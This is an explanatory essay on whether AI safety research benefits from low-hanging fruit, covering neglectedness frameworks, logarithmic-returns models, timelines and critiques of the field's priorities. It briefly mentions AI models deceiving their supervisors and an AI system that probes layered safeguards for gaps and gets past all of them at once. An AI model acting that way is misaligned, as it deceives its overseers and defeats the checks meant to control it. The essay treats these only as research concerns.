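# Diminishing returns and early progress in AI safety research

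## The argument and what it claims

AI safety research is work meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Its largest technical part is alignment research, in which researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Companies that build chatbots use a basic form of alignment when they have people rate a model's answers and then train the model to give answers like the highly rated ones. Other alignment researchers study how models work internally, set up situations in which a model might deceive its users, or look for ways to supervise systems whose work is too complicated for people to check. The field is small compared with the rest of AI research and about twenty-five years old at most.

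Many people who work in AI safety or fund it are encouraged by how small the field is. They reason that a small, young field should still have easy and valuable discoveries within reach, usually called low-hanging fruit, so early effort should produce a lot of progress. This reasoning depends on several separate claims about research, and people have drawn at least three different conclusions from it.

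### Effort and its returns

A researcher-year is one person's full-time research for one year. Twenty people working for five years contribute 100 researcher-years, as do a hundred people working for one year. A field's cumulative effort, written R, is the total number of researcher-years contributed since the field began. This unit allows comparisons between projects of very different lengths. For instance, *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) compares alignment with the work of making steam engines safe, which took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years between about 1700 and 1900. The post's author had an AI model compile this rough figure, and a reader objected that a year of research achieves more with today's tools than it did in the nineteenth century.

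Effort has diminishing returns when each additional unit yields less progress than the one before. With logarithmic returns, every doubling of cumulative effort yields the same amount of progress, so going from 100 researcher-years to 200 adds as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. The marginal return is the progress that one more researcher-year adds. A field's pace is the progress the whole field makes per calendar year, which is roughly the marginal return multiplied by the number of researchers.

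### How people compare problems

The argument about young fields owes much of its popularity to a method for deciding which of the world's problems deserve more effort. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers, set out a quantitative version in *A framework for comparing global problems* (2017), building on an earlier scheme from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It has three factors. Importance is the good that solving the problem would do. Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few people, or how little money, the problem already has, and it enters the calculation as the proportional increase in effort that one extra person represents:

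good done per extra person = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort per extra person)

The middle terms are chosen so that they cancel. A new person raises a field's total effort by 1% if it has 100 people, but by only 0.01% if it has 10,000. If the two problems are equally important and tractable, the newcomer does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field. 80,000 Hours expects returns to fall as a field grows, since people take the best opportunities first.

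How much neglectedness matters when comparing problems depends on how much the other factors vary. 80,000 Hours uses scales that span a factor of a hundred million for importance, a million for neglectedness and ten thousand for tractability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* estimates that tractability actually varies less, by two to three orders of magnitude among the problems that people spend time analysing. On that view, much of the comparison depends on how many people work on each problem. But the estimate assumes roughly logarithmic returns, so it can't be used as evidence that returns are logarithmic.

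A cause can also be neglected for a good reason. Very few institutes work on the causes of ageing, and 80,000 Hours notes that this is partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. A low headcount can also leave out indirect work. Much of the progress on ageing probably comes from biomedical research with other aims, and something similar could be true of AI safety, since ordinary AI developers also want systems that follow instructions. *Against neglectedness* raises a more basic objection, that the method does not apply to causes in which progress does little good until the work is complete.

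### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument for early progress has four premises.

1. The problems that make up AI safety differ widely in difficulty.
2. Researchers can find the easier problems first.
3. Solutions to the easier problems add up to something that matters for safety.
4. The field is small and young, so most of the easier problems are still unsolved.

Returns to research fall when problems vary widely in difficulty and researchers tend to start with the easier ones. If every problem took the same effort, a researcher-year would achieve as much in the field's hundredth year as in its first. Researchers do not need to know in advance which problems are easy. A group that tries many ideas for a month each and drops those that aren't working will solve the easy problems early. The pattern would not hold in a field where people cannot tell whether they have solved anything,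 because they could not separate the failures from the successes.

The third premise matters most in disputes about AI safety. Someone can accept that the field has many easy problems and still deny that solving them helps, if the danger comes from a hard problem that those solutions don't address. The fourth premise concerns the total effort put into a field, not its age. By that measure, a field where three people have worked for forty years is at an earlier stage than one where a thousand people have worked for about a year.

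### Three conclusions

The argument's most modest conclusion is that one more researcher achieves more in AI safety than in a crowded field. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese treated the value of additional work in an area as proportional to how neglected the area is. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the case at more length in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.) He compared some 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 machine-learning researchers, and counted about seven people on the OpenAI team that worked on aligning systems more capable than their supervisors. He argued that bringing in excellent machine-learning researchers could multiply both the amount and the quality of the effort. The field has grown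 since, so the ratio is out of date, but the argument does not depend on the exact number.

People who cite Aschenbrenner's headcount tend to leave out a condition he attached. He wrote that current methods depend on human supervision and will fail once people can no longer judge what a system does, and that hardly anyone was working on this problem directly. The leading companies planned to improve existing methods step by step and enlist AI systems to help. He expected this plan to produce many easy results but still fail in many possible futures. His essay therefore supports a high marginal return for researchers who work on the supervision problem, but gives much less support to the premise that easy results add up to safety.

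A bolder conclusion is that the field as a whole will advance quickly while it is young. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has come closest to stating it outright. In *Concrete reasons for hope about AI* (2023), he granted that there were strong theoretical arguments that alignment is difficult, and that there had been little practical progress on aligning general-purpose systems. But he said that practical work had become possible only a few years earlier, with large language models, and only in a few laboratories. He added that computer scientists have often found easy, useful versions of problems that are intractable in theory. SMT solvers, for instance, are programs that check whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. No known method does this quickly for every large case, but the solvers handle most cases that engineers encounter. Hatfield-Dodds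 expected more hands-on alignment research to produce a "similarly rich vein of empirical results".

He expected a flow of results but did not promise a solution. In the same essay, he left open whether alignment is as hard as the steam engine, fusion power, or the P versus NP problem, a question about the limits of computation that mathematicians have not settled in half a century. He also treated the arrival of language models as a fresh start. This supports the premise that the field is young, because a new kind of object to experiment on can give a field easy problems again after it has exhausted its earlier ones.

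Others expected progress to be slow at first and faster later, contrary to the low-hanging-fruit picture. Alignment is, or was for most of its history, a pre-paradigmatic field, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on its basic questions, methods and standards of success. The alignment researcher John Wentworth reasoned that a young field is slow because its members have not yet agreed on what to do. He had hoped that alignment would progress much faster once it left this stage and had shared methods to build on, but in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) he called that hope "basically dead".

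The remaining conclusion is that slight progress so far is weak evidence of how hard the problem is. Kat Woods and Amber Dawn Ace stated this most clearly in *Two reasons we might be closer to solving alignment than it seems* (2022). Their first reason is that researchers are poor at forecasting their own success. Wilbur Wright, for example, thought powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped to build the first aeroplane. Their second reason is that the effort has been small. They counted about 150 people working full-time on technical AI safety, up from perhaps five a decade earlier, and guessed that the problem needed tens of thousands of people for several decades. With so few people working on it, they wrote, a lot of progress would have been surprising. They were arguing against certainty of failure, and still thought estimates of catastrophe as high as 95% defensible.

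Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had made a similar point in an interview that Asya Bergal quotes in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (2020). He learned little about a problem's difficulty from a few failed attempts, because in his experience such problems are often solved after about ten years of work. He said that many randomly generated algorithmic problems are impossible. Of the rest, many take a year to solve, and many of those left over take ten or a hundred. Problems that are solvable but need an enormous effort are rare, he said, and they are rarer the cleaner the problem is. Alignment is not a clean problem, since researchers still dispute what would count as solving it, so his experience with algorithms applies only partly.

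Suppose one person thinks alignment needs 1,000 researcher-years and another thinks it needs 100,000. After 200 researcher-years without a solution, neither has a reason to change their mind, because both expected this. After 5,000, the first person is wrong. Failure rules out only the levels of difficulty that the work so far should have overcome, so limited effort becomes a weaker excuse for the lack of a solution every year that the field grows.

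By 2026 people were also applying the same reasoning to fast progress. If slow progress on an early, easy part of a problem is weak evidence about the whole, so is fast progress. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that fairly simple changes to training had made the company's models much better behaved over six months of 2025. He warned that this was an easy version of alignment, in which people can still read and understand the models' outputs. His colleague Evan Hubinger argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the reasons to expect one central part of alignment to be hard did not yet apply.

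### Fast progress and excuses for slow progress

The claims about pace and about difficulty are hard to reconcile. Anyone who expects a young field to advance quickly should be disappointed when it does not, but Woods and Ace treat slow progress as what a young field should produce. They acknowledge the opposing view in passing, writing that scientific breakthroughs usually take thousands of scientists working for decades, except for the lucky few at the start of the Enlightenment, who had plenty of low-hanging fruit. They placed alignment with the ordinary cases. A supporter who cites both their post and the low-hanging-fruit argument can end up with a position that no track record would count against.

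The claims about the marginal return and about difficulty can both be true, because a field can make a lot of progress per researcher each year and still make little progress overall. Suppose a small field has 100 researchers who each produce 3 units of progress a year, and a crowded field has 10,000 who each produce 0.1 units. A newcomer achieves thirty times as much in the small field, but that field advances by 300 units a year while the crowded one advances by 1,000. If the small field's problem needs 100,000 units, five years of work will have solved 1.5% of it, and an outsider will see almost no progress.

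The four premises give less support to the claim about pace. With a steady workforce and falling returns, a field moves faster at the beginning than in its later years. But the premises do not imply that it moves fast compared with other fields, or fast enough to be ready before very capable AI systems arrive. That would require the number of researchers to be large already or to grow quickly, which is a further assumption about money and recruitment.

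The small size of the AI safety field can explain why nobody has solved the whole problem, but not an absence of small successes. If easy discoveries are plentiful, the first few hundred researcher-years should turn some of them up. The test of the low-hanging-fruit argument is therefore output per researcher-year, and whether that output makes AI systems safer.

### What would count as evidence

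Mathematical models can show how steeply returns fall if problems vary in difficulty and researchers start with the easier ones, and under what conditions early work yields little instead. They cannot show that any of the premises is true. The histories of other sciences provide evidence on whether researchers tackle easier problems first, because historians and economists can track output per researcher over decades in some fields. Judging whether AI safety is still small and young requires counting the researcher-years spent so far and estimating how many the problem will take.

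It is harder to test whether the easier solutions add up to something that matters. The best evidence is how safety research has changed the behaviour of AI systems, and whether those changes last as the systems become more capable. Experiments with automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and evaluate alignment experiments, can provide evidence about how much solutions vary in difficulty and the order in which they are found. These agents can put a great deal of effort into one problem within days, so their operators can see whether the gains come early and then tail off. The agents could also bring a field's early period to an end quickly, if their work counts towards R as human work does.

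## Models in which early effort yields most

In several mathematical models, the first researcher-years in a field achieve more than later ones. The best known are by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who wanted to know how to choose between problems of unknown difficulty. His examples included fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture (an unproved claim about prime numbers) and writing down human values in a concrete form. He outlined the approach at a conference in Oxford in July 2014 and developed it in a series of posts. One of his derivations shows that work on a single problem has logarithmic returns, but only in expectation. The other shows that the actual progress of a whole field follows logarithmic returns.

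### One problem of unknown difficulty

Suppose a problem takes a fixed number of researcher-years, D, to solve. Any effort short of D achieves nothing, and effort equal to D solves the problem. Someone who knew D would see a single jump at D, not diminishing returns. But people who don't know D can only estimate how likely a given amount of effort is to be enough.

Cotton-Barratt has in mind people so uncertain that they would not put more than about 30% on D lying between any number and ten times that number. As a rough description of their beliefs he proposes a log-uniform prior. A prior is the set of probabilities that someone holds before work on the problem provides any evidence. Under a log-uniform one, every tenfold range between the lowest plausible difficulty, x, and the highest, y, is equally likely to contain D. The chance of success by the time effort reaches z is then the share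 of the whole range that z has covered, on a logarithmic scale:

chance of success by effort z = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

If x is 100 researcher-years and y is 1,000,000, the range contains four tenfold increases, each of which adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Each doubling adds about 7.5 points, whether effort goes from 100 to 200 researcher-years or from 100,000 to 200,000.

The value of one more researcher-year is the slope of this curve, 1/(z × ln(y/x)), which is inversely proportional to the effort already spent. With the same x and y, the researcher-year after the first 1,000 has about a one in 9,200 chance of being the one that solves the problem. After the first 10,000, the chance is about one in 92,000.

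Those are the odds before anyone starts. People who have already spent z without success know that D is larger than z, so they should drop the easier possibilities and rescale the rest. Their chance of success per extra researcher-year is then 1/(z × ln(y/z)), which is about one in 6,900 after 1,000 researcher-years and one in 46,000 after 10,000. This chance still falls as effort grows, but a little more slowly than the original odds. It starts to rise once effort passes about 37% of y, but only because the model assumes that y researcher-years will be enough. People who suspect that a problem has no solution should ignore that part of the curve.

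Cotton-Barratt got almost the same answer starting instead from a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and in which very high difficulties become gradually less likely at a rate set by a number α. The chance of success per extra researcher-year after z failures is then α/z. The 1/z pattern therefore does not depend much on the exact prior, as long as the prior is spread widely enough.

The logarithmic model depends on ignorance about the problem. If a project includes a routine part that must take 1,000 researcher-years, no smaller effort can succeed, and early returns are zero. If a slow but certain method would take 100,000, there may be a large probability that the project will need exactly that much work. A commenter on an essay about tractability made the same point with COVID vaccines. Raising total spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have brought vaccines to billions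 of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have. The commenter called logarithmic returns "an ignorance prior", to be dropped once someone understands the problem's structure.

The single-problem model also gives no reason to expect visible early progress. Early researcher-years have the best chance of solving the problem, but that chance is small, and the first thousand will most likely produce nothing. Solving sub-questions also doesn't help much in judging what is left, because, as Cotton-Barratt points out, one sub-question may account for almost all of the difficulty.

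Wide uncertainty about a problem's difficulty also limits how much any one group can expect to contribute. Suppose a funder's best guess is that alignment will take 45,000 researcher-years, that the rest of the world will supply 40,000 before the solution is needed, and that the funder could pay for 10,000 more. If that guess were right, the funder's money would determine whether alignment was solved in time. But if the difficulty could lie anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, raising the total from 40,000 to 50,000 adds only 2.4 percentage points to the chance of success. If the funder could narrow the range to between 20,000 and 100,000, the same money would add about 14 points. Using a single best guess for the difficulty can therefore exaggerate the value of a contribution many times over. An increase of two or three percentage points may still be well worth the money if the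 problem is important enough.

### A field of many problems

Most fields contain many problems, and solving some of them is useful even if others stay open. Cotton-Barratt showed that the actual returns in such a field, as well as the expected returns, can be logarithmic. He assumed that the difficulties of the problems are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not, on the whole, more valuable than easier ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than all the others.

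A hypothetical field has 50 problems that take about 1 researcher-year each, 50 that take about 10, and 50 that take about 100. Solving the first group takes 50 researcher-years, the second 500, and the third 5,000. Because difficulty and benefit are unrelated, all three groups are worth about the same. The field therefore has to multiply its total effort by roughly ten for each equal gain. If difficulties are spread smoothly, each doubling of total effort adds about the same benefit.

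The order in which researchers tackle problems also matters, and Cotton-Barratt compared three cases. Researchers who know everything about the problems would start with those that offer the most benefit for their cost. Researchers who know only how hard the problems are would start with the easiest. Researchers who know nothing would divide their effort equally among all the problems at once. Real researchers know something, so he expected their results to fall between the extremes.

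Cotton-Barratt illustrated this with a field of 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes 1 unit of effort, and each of the others is 1.05 times as hard as the one before, so the hardest takes 125. Solving all of them takes 2,610 units. (He gives the total as 2,484, which is the sum for 99 problems.) If researchers start with the easiest, 10 units of effort solve 8 problems, 100 units solve 36, and 1,000 units solve 80. The last 20 problems take more effort than the first 80. Since every problem is worth the same, working from easiest to hardest is also the best order.

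The pattern is easier to see if effort doubles from row to row:

| Effort spent | Problems solved | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | – |
| 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 40 | 22 | 8 |
| 80 | 32 | 10 |
| 160 | 45 | 13 |
| 320 | 58 | 13 |
| 640 | 71 | 13 |
| 1,280 | 85 | 14 |
| 2,560 | 99 | 14 |

From about 80 units onwards, each doubling solves 13 or 14 more problems, as logarithmic returns require.

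Researchers who spread their effort evenly do much worse at first than those who start with the easiest problems. They have solved 16 problems after 200 units of effort, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000, compared with 49, 80 and 94. The gap is widest at the very beginning. Spreading 100 units over 100 problems gives each a single unit, which is enough to solve only one, while starting with the easiest solves 36. Both groups solve the problems in the same order, so the entire difference comes from the effort that even spreaders have put into harder problems they are still working on.

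Spreading work evenly also makes returns fall more slowly later on. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the yield of an extra unit drops by a factor of about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. This happens because solved problems leave the list and each remaining problem gets a larger share of the effort. Cotton-Barratt doubted that this happens in real research, where more work on a field usually raises more questions. With 200 problems on the list instead of 100, the yield in his example drops by a factor of 1.9, which is close to a halving.

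### Where the logarithmic law fails

Cotton-Barratt calls his result a "law of logarithmic returns", but he means that it is a good first approximation, like Moore's law. He says it can break down at the beginning of a field, when returns may be higher than the law predicts, and towards the end, when they may be lower.

The logarithmic law fails at both the beginning and the end of his example. After 2,610 units of effort, there are no problems left to solve. At the beginning, a logarithmic curve that fits the later rows of the table would put progress at zero after 20 units, when the field has already solved 14 problems. The first few doublings of effort also add 4, 6, 8 and then 10 problems, whereas under the law each would add the same number. The early mismatch arises because no problem in the example takes less than 1 unit to solve. A new field has plenty of problems of about the same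 low difficulty, and researchers can solve many of them before noticing that they are getting harder. One empirical study that Cotton-Barratt cites likewise fits a square-root curve to new fields and a logarithmic one to mature fields.

This is awkward for the low-hanging-fruit argument, because it applies the law to a young field, where the law's author trusts it least. The premise that early work is productive still holds, because returns fall more gently at first than the law implies. But whether a small field can keep up with a large one depends heavily on which curve is right.

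*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* gives a more general rule. The rule assumes that a field ranks all its possible work by progress per researcher-year and does the best work first. Returns then depend on how much more work becomes worth doing each time the field halves the lowest yield it will accept. If the total amount of acceptable work doubles with each halving, returns are logarithmic, and the post's author worked out that the 100-problem example belongs to this case. If the total quadruples, progress grows with the square root of effort. Progress therefore slows less in a field with a lot of moderately useful work than in one with a few excellent projects and little else worth doing.

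In the comments under the post, Cotton-Barratt still leaned towards the logarithmic model for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs. He thought a gentler curve might fit opportunities to fund research, because a funder who advertises can always find mediocre projects to pay for. The choice of model may therefore depend on what people count as progress, and counting published papers would probably show milder diminishing returns than counting breakthroughs.

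Open Philanthropy has by default treated the returns to its grants as logarithmic, which means that each doubling of spending halves the value of an extra dollar. In 2021 it used a flatter curve for GiveWell, a non-profit that recommends charities. On that curve, each doubling lowers the value of an extra dollar by about 23%.

### From returns to pace

Cotton-Barratt's law relates progress to cumulative effort. To find a field's pace, write progress as

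progress = k × ln(R/R0)

where R is cumulative effort as before, R0 is the effort at which the law begins to apply, and k measures how much the field gains from a proportional increase in effort. A doubling of R is worth about 0.69k. Differentiating with respect to time gives

pace = k × (researcher-years added per year) / R

So pace is k times the yearly proportional growth of R. A field's headcount matters only in comparison with the work already behind it.

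If the number of researchers has been constant since the field began, R is headcount multiplied by age. Headcount cancels out, so the pace is k divided by the field's age. A field of 50 people and a field of 5,000 would both move half as fast in their twentieth year as in their tenth. If a field grows exponentially, R grows by the same percentage every year and the pace stays constant. Cotton-Barratt derives this as a corollary. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had earlier reasoned in the opposite direction, inferring a logarithmic law from steady scientific output and exponentially growing resources.

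A field must recruit heavily to keep progressing at a steady pace. Suppose it has 600 people and 2,000 researcher-years behind it. Over the next year, R rises by 30% and the field gains k × ln(1.3), or about 0.26k. To gain that much every year, it would need about 8,300 people by the eleventh year. If it stayed at 600, it would gain only about 0.07k that year.

A field with 60,000 people and 200,000 researcher-years behind it is a hundred times larger than the first on both counts, but it also raises R by 30% in a year and gains 0.26k. The small field makes the same progress with a hundredth of the labor, but no faster. A field with 600 people and 20,000 researcher-years behind it is as small as the first, but it gains only 0.03k a year because it raises R by only 3%. Under the logarithmic law, then, a smaller field needs less labor to make the same progress, and a field progresses faster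 when it is young and growing.

The square-root law gives a different result. If progress is c × √R, for some constant c, a larger field is faster even when the two fields are equally young:

| Researchers | Past researcher-years | Yearly gain, logarithmic law | Yearly gain, square-root law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2,000 | 0.26k | 6.3c |
| 60,000 | 200,000 | 0.26k | 62.7c |
| 600 | 20,000 | 0.03k | 2.1c |

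Under the square-root law, the field with 60,000 people moves ten times as fast as the smaller one. The small field still makes more progress per person, but by a factor of ten rather than a hundred. Exponential growth in the field also speeds up progress under this law, rather than only keeping the pace steady. So if young fields follow something like a square-root curve, their small size slows them down, and people who want rapid progress should want them to grow.

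All these comparisons assume that k (or c) is the same in both fields. Someone with a good measure of a field's progress could estimate it from the field's history. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of medical research. If investment grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in investment adds about 0.6 months. By the same arithmetic, a doubling adds about 14 months. AI safety has no agreed measure of progress, so people have had to argue about its k on more general grounds.

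### How much tractability can vary

Thomas Kwa made one such argument in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. Under logarithmic returns, tractability is k in other units. His baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by the next doubling.

A problem ten times less tractable than the baseline would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, for the same 10% chance of being solved. Kwa thinks few problems are this hard, provided they can be solved in theory. With a thousand times the effort, he expects humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of founding a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved with the next doubling, and people rarely find an important problem that close to being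 solved. Most problems that people seriously consider should therefore have between a 1% and 100% chance of being solved per doubling.

Kwa also lists exceptions. Some jobs, such as clearing rubbish from a yard, take effort in proportion to their size, without strongly diminishing returns. Other problems may be impossible, and for some nobody has a plan of attack. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack them. Critics of alignment research sometimes place its central problem in this group, and if they are right, Kwa's lower limit does not apply to it.

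One commenter thought the argument fails for extremely neglected fields in general, partly because such a field may have no organisation able to use new money. The commenter had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found nobody to fund. Another pointed out that tractability depends on where people draw a problem's boundaries. If a researcher solves alignment after twenty years, then on the final day "solve alignment" and "finish the last step" describe the same work, but the first is a much larger problem, so the day's work solves a much smaller share of it.

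How good an investment AI safety seems depends a good deal on how the field is defined. An advocate can make the field look more important by including problems that nobody yet knows how to approach, and then cite the hundredfold range to argue that its tractability cannot have fallen by much. The field would then seem to be a better investment, even though new researchers would still be doing the same work as before.

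Even if Kwa is right, a hundredfold difference in k is large enough to cancel the advantage of the small field in the earlier comparison, which needed a hundredth as much effort per unit of progress as the large one. Headcounts can settle the comparison only when the fields differ in size by much more than a factor of a hundred, or when there is some other reason to think they are about equally tractable.

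### Early work and deadlines

The models so far measure what a researcher-year adds at the time of the work, but its lasting value can be much smaller. *Estimating the cost effectiveness of research*, an overview of Cotton-Barratt's series, points out that researchers will probably solve any solvable problem eventually. They will make the easy discoveries soon. Cotton-Barratt therefore compares what would happen with and without the extra work.

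Suppose a field with 2,000 researcher-years behind it receives 100 extra. Under the logarithmic law, it immediately gains about 0.05k. If everyone else carries on as before, then by the time the field would have reached 20,000 researcher-years, it has 20,100 and is ahead by only about 0.005k, because others would have found most of what the extra researchers discovered. When people must solve a problem by a deadline, the value of a researcher-year depends on the total effort by that deadline, so an early one is worth no more than a late one unless it draws other people in. If the 100 researcher-years attracted enough newcomers to keep total effort 5% higher throughout, the full 0.05k gain would last.

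This has a consequence for AI safety, because nobody knows when the deadline is. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work that would help if human-level AI arrived within twenty years with work that would help if it arrived in the fifty years after that. He took it that almost everyone thought the later period much more likely. But if AI comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on its safety, and each researcher-year will be a larger share of the total. With logarithmic returns, the ratio of the two values is

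value of work for early AI / value of work for late AI = (relative likelihood of early AI) × (relative usefulness of present work) × (total effort if AI is late / total effort if AI is early)

Present work may be more useful for early AI because researchers can see more clearly what they will need. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the formula's terms. Their median answers were 0.22 for relative likelihood, 1.5 for relative usefulness and 10 for the ratio of total effort. Multiplied together, these make work aimed at early AI about 3.3 times as valuable as work aimed at late AI, even though early AI was judged less than a quarter as likely.

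Cotton-Barratt paired this with a calculation that favors the later scenario, which assumes that extra work helps by making the field grow. If work on each scenario expands exponentially from what people have already done, a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost at the deadline, however far off the deadline is, so early deadlines lose their advantage. Extra work is then worth more in a scenario that has received less so far, and the median estimate was that the later scenario had received three times as much work as the early one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on the later scenario about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two results. He concluded that neither kind of work was orders of magnitude better than the other, and that the case for more attention to early scenarios was weak but serious.

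The result is based on only eight people's estimates of the relative likelihood and only five estimates of each of the other quantities. Estimates of the ratio of total effort ranged from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 instead of the median of 10 lowers the result from 3.3 to about 0.5. The shape of the returns matters just as much, and Cotton-Barratt warned that his conclusions could change if returns diminished at a different rate. With square-root returns, an extra researcher-year is still about a third as valuable when total effort is ten times larger, and the direct value of the two kinds of work is almost equal. The likelihood estimates are also more than ten years old. Someone who now considers early and late arrival equally likely would get 15 from the same formula, with the other medians unchanged.

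A recent reply, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, compares how much good people could do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each date is. The note, which describes itself as rough, accepts that the earliest scenario is the most neglected. But it argues that a later date would give people more time to train researchers, build organisations and work out which problems matter, and that money could earn a return in the meantime. It also estimates that, if humans kept control of AI, the future would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, largely because very fast change makes it easier for a few people to seize power.

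They conclude that experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on the shorter timelines, since skilled people will be scarcer than money if AI comes soon. They suggest that funders focus closer to 2035, when more projects could use large sums. To support waiting, they note that the effective altruism community, the source of much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10–25% a year. Under the logarithmic law, however, such growth does not by itself justify waiting. A group's influence on the outcome depends on its share of all the work done by the deadline, so if its resources grow by 25% a year while the field's cumulative effort grows by 30%, its influence shrinks each year it waits.

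## Models in which early effort yields little

Some critics of the low-hanging-fruit argument think AI safety violates Cotton-Barratt's assumptions about value, because one hard problem matters far more than all the easier ones. Others think that a young field lacks the concepts it needs to use its effort well, that some of the work takes decades however many people join, or that rapid growth makes a field worse. The field may also be small because people tried the problem and gave up.

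### One hard problem may hold most of the value

In Cotton-Barratt's example of 100 problems, each problem has the same value. Suppose instead that the hardest one has 90% of the value and the other 99 share the rest. Researchers who start with the easiest will spend 2,484 units of effort, about 95% of the total, to gain 10% of the value. The hardest problem will take the last 125 units or so and yield the other 90%, so anyone who knew this would start with it.

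Something similar happens when several parts must all work for any of them to be useful. Suppose a safe AI system needs five such parts, and each has an 80% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all five work is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 33%. If a field improves all five parts at the same rate, most of the benefit comes near the end:

| Chance that each part works | Chance that all five work |
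|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 1% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 100% | 100% |

Uneven progress makes the hard part matter even more. If four parts each have a 90% chance of working and the fifth has a 10% chance, the whole has a 6.6% chance. Raising one of the first four to 100% adds 0.7 percentage points, while raising the fifth from 10% to 20% adds 6.6 points, nine times as much.

The result is very different if the five parts are backups for one another. Suppose each is a safeguard that catches 20% of dangerous actions, independently of the others. Two safeguards catch 36%, and all five catch 67%. Each adds less than the one before, consistent with the low-hanging-fruit argument, but even weak safeguards help. However, an AI system that understood the safeguards well enough to look for gaps might get past all five in the same way, and then the other four would add almost nothing to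 the first.

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* tries to explain why researchers don't notice and work on a problem that matters this much. He compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. He attributes this mostly to selection. Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the people supervising it have been fooled. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. He produces some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Funders can see that Bob is making progress on something, but they can hardly measure whether it helps humanity survive.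 As this repeats with more researchers, most of the field ends up working on easy problems.

Wentworth thinks the same selection affects companies. The head of an AI company who wants to win the race to AGI will adopt whichever theory of safety seems to permit racing. Wentworth also thinks that a researcher who glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees no way to begin, and turns to something easier will then find a justification. She may say that the easier version is useful progress, or that it will help align near-term systems that can solve the rest.

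Wentworth assumes that most of the field is searching in the wrong place and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He also grants that the selection effects he describes would push people towards easy problems even if those were the right ones to work on. The number of people working on easy problems is therefore poor evidence that those problems are unimportant. Someone has to show separately that the hard problem exists and that the easier work makes no progress on it.

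People who think the field is avoiding its core problem also disagree about where that problem lies. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner complained that many researchers did abstract theory with little connection to real models, while Wentworth's best hopes include people he met at a theory conference. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, Wentworth suggests finding the core problem by looking for obstacles that remain under many different assumptions about how AI will develop, since these are the most likely to remain under assumptions nobody has thought of yet. Researchers with different plans should keep running into such an obstacle. He chose to study abstraction for this reason. Such convergence would be better evidence than any one researcher's conviction, though researchers who read one another's work can also converge on a mistake.

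Thomas Kwa, who made the estimate about tractability, replied to Wentworth that people usually solve hard problems by working on easier related ones. Complexity theorists, for example, rarely attack P versus NP directly, and instead study simpler models of computation in the hope of finding methods that carry over. Similarly, many alignment researchers have thought about how to solve the whole problem, realised they could not write down a solution, and moved to parts where they could make some progress. A later reviewer of Wentworth's post agreed that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation by tractability, but objected to his guesses about other people's psychology. Another reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but doubted that researchers must aim directly at the big problem, since people with good taste can do valuable work by following their curiosity.

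Kwa's reply works only if the easier problems are related to the hard one. P versus NP is an awkward example here, because decades of work on easier versions have not solved it, and at least one of the main approaches seems to have stalled. Mathematicians have an advantage over alignment researchers, since they can prove exactly what an easier result implies for the original problem. In alignment, researchers disagree about whether a method's success on today's models is good evidence about far more capable ones.

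Some fields have no single hard problem. One participant in an online exchange gave medicine, mechanical engineering, computer chess and the development of more capable AI as examples. AI developers can improve the training data, the network's architecture and the hardware separately, and the gains multiply. Every part already works to some extent, so a 10% improvement to any part improves the whole by 10%. Multiplication caused trouble in the five-part example because one part had almost no chance of working.

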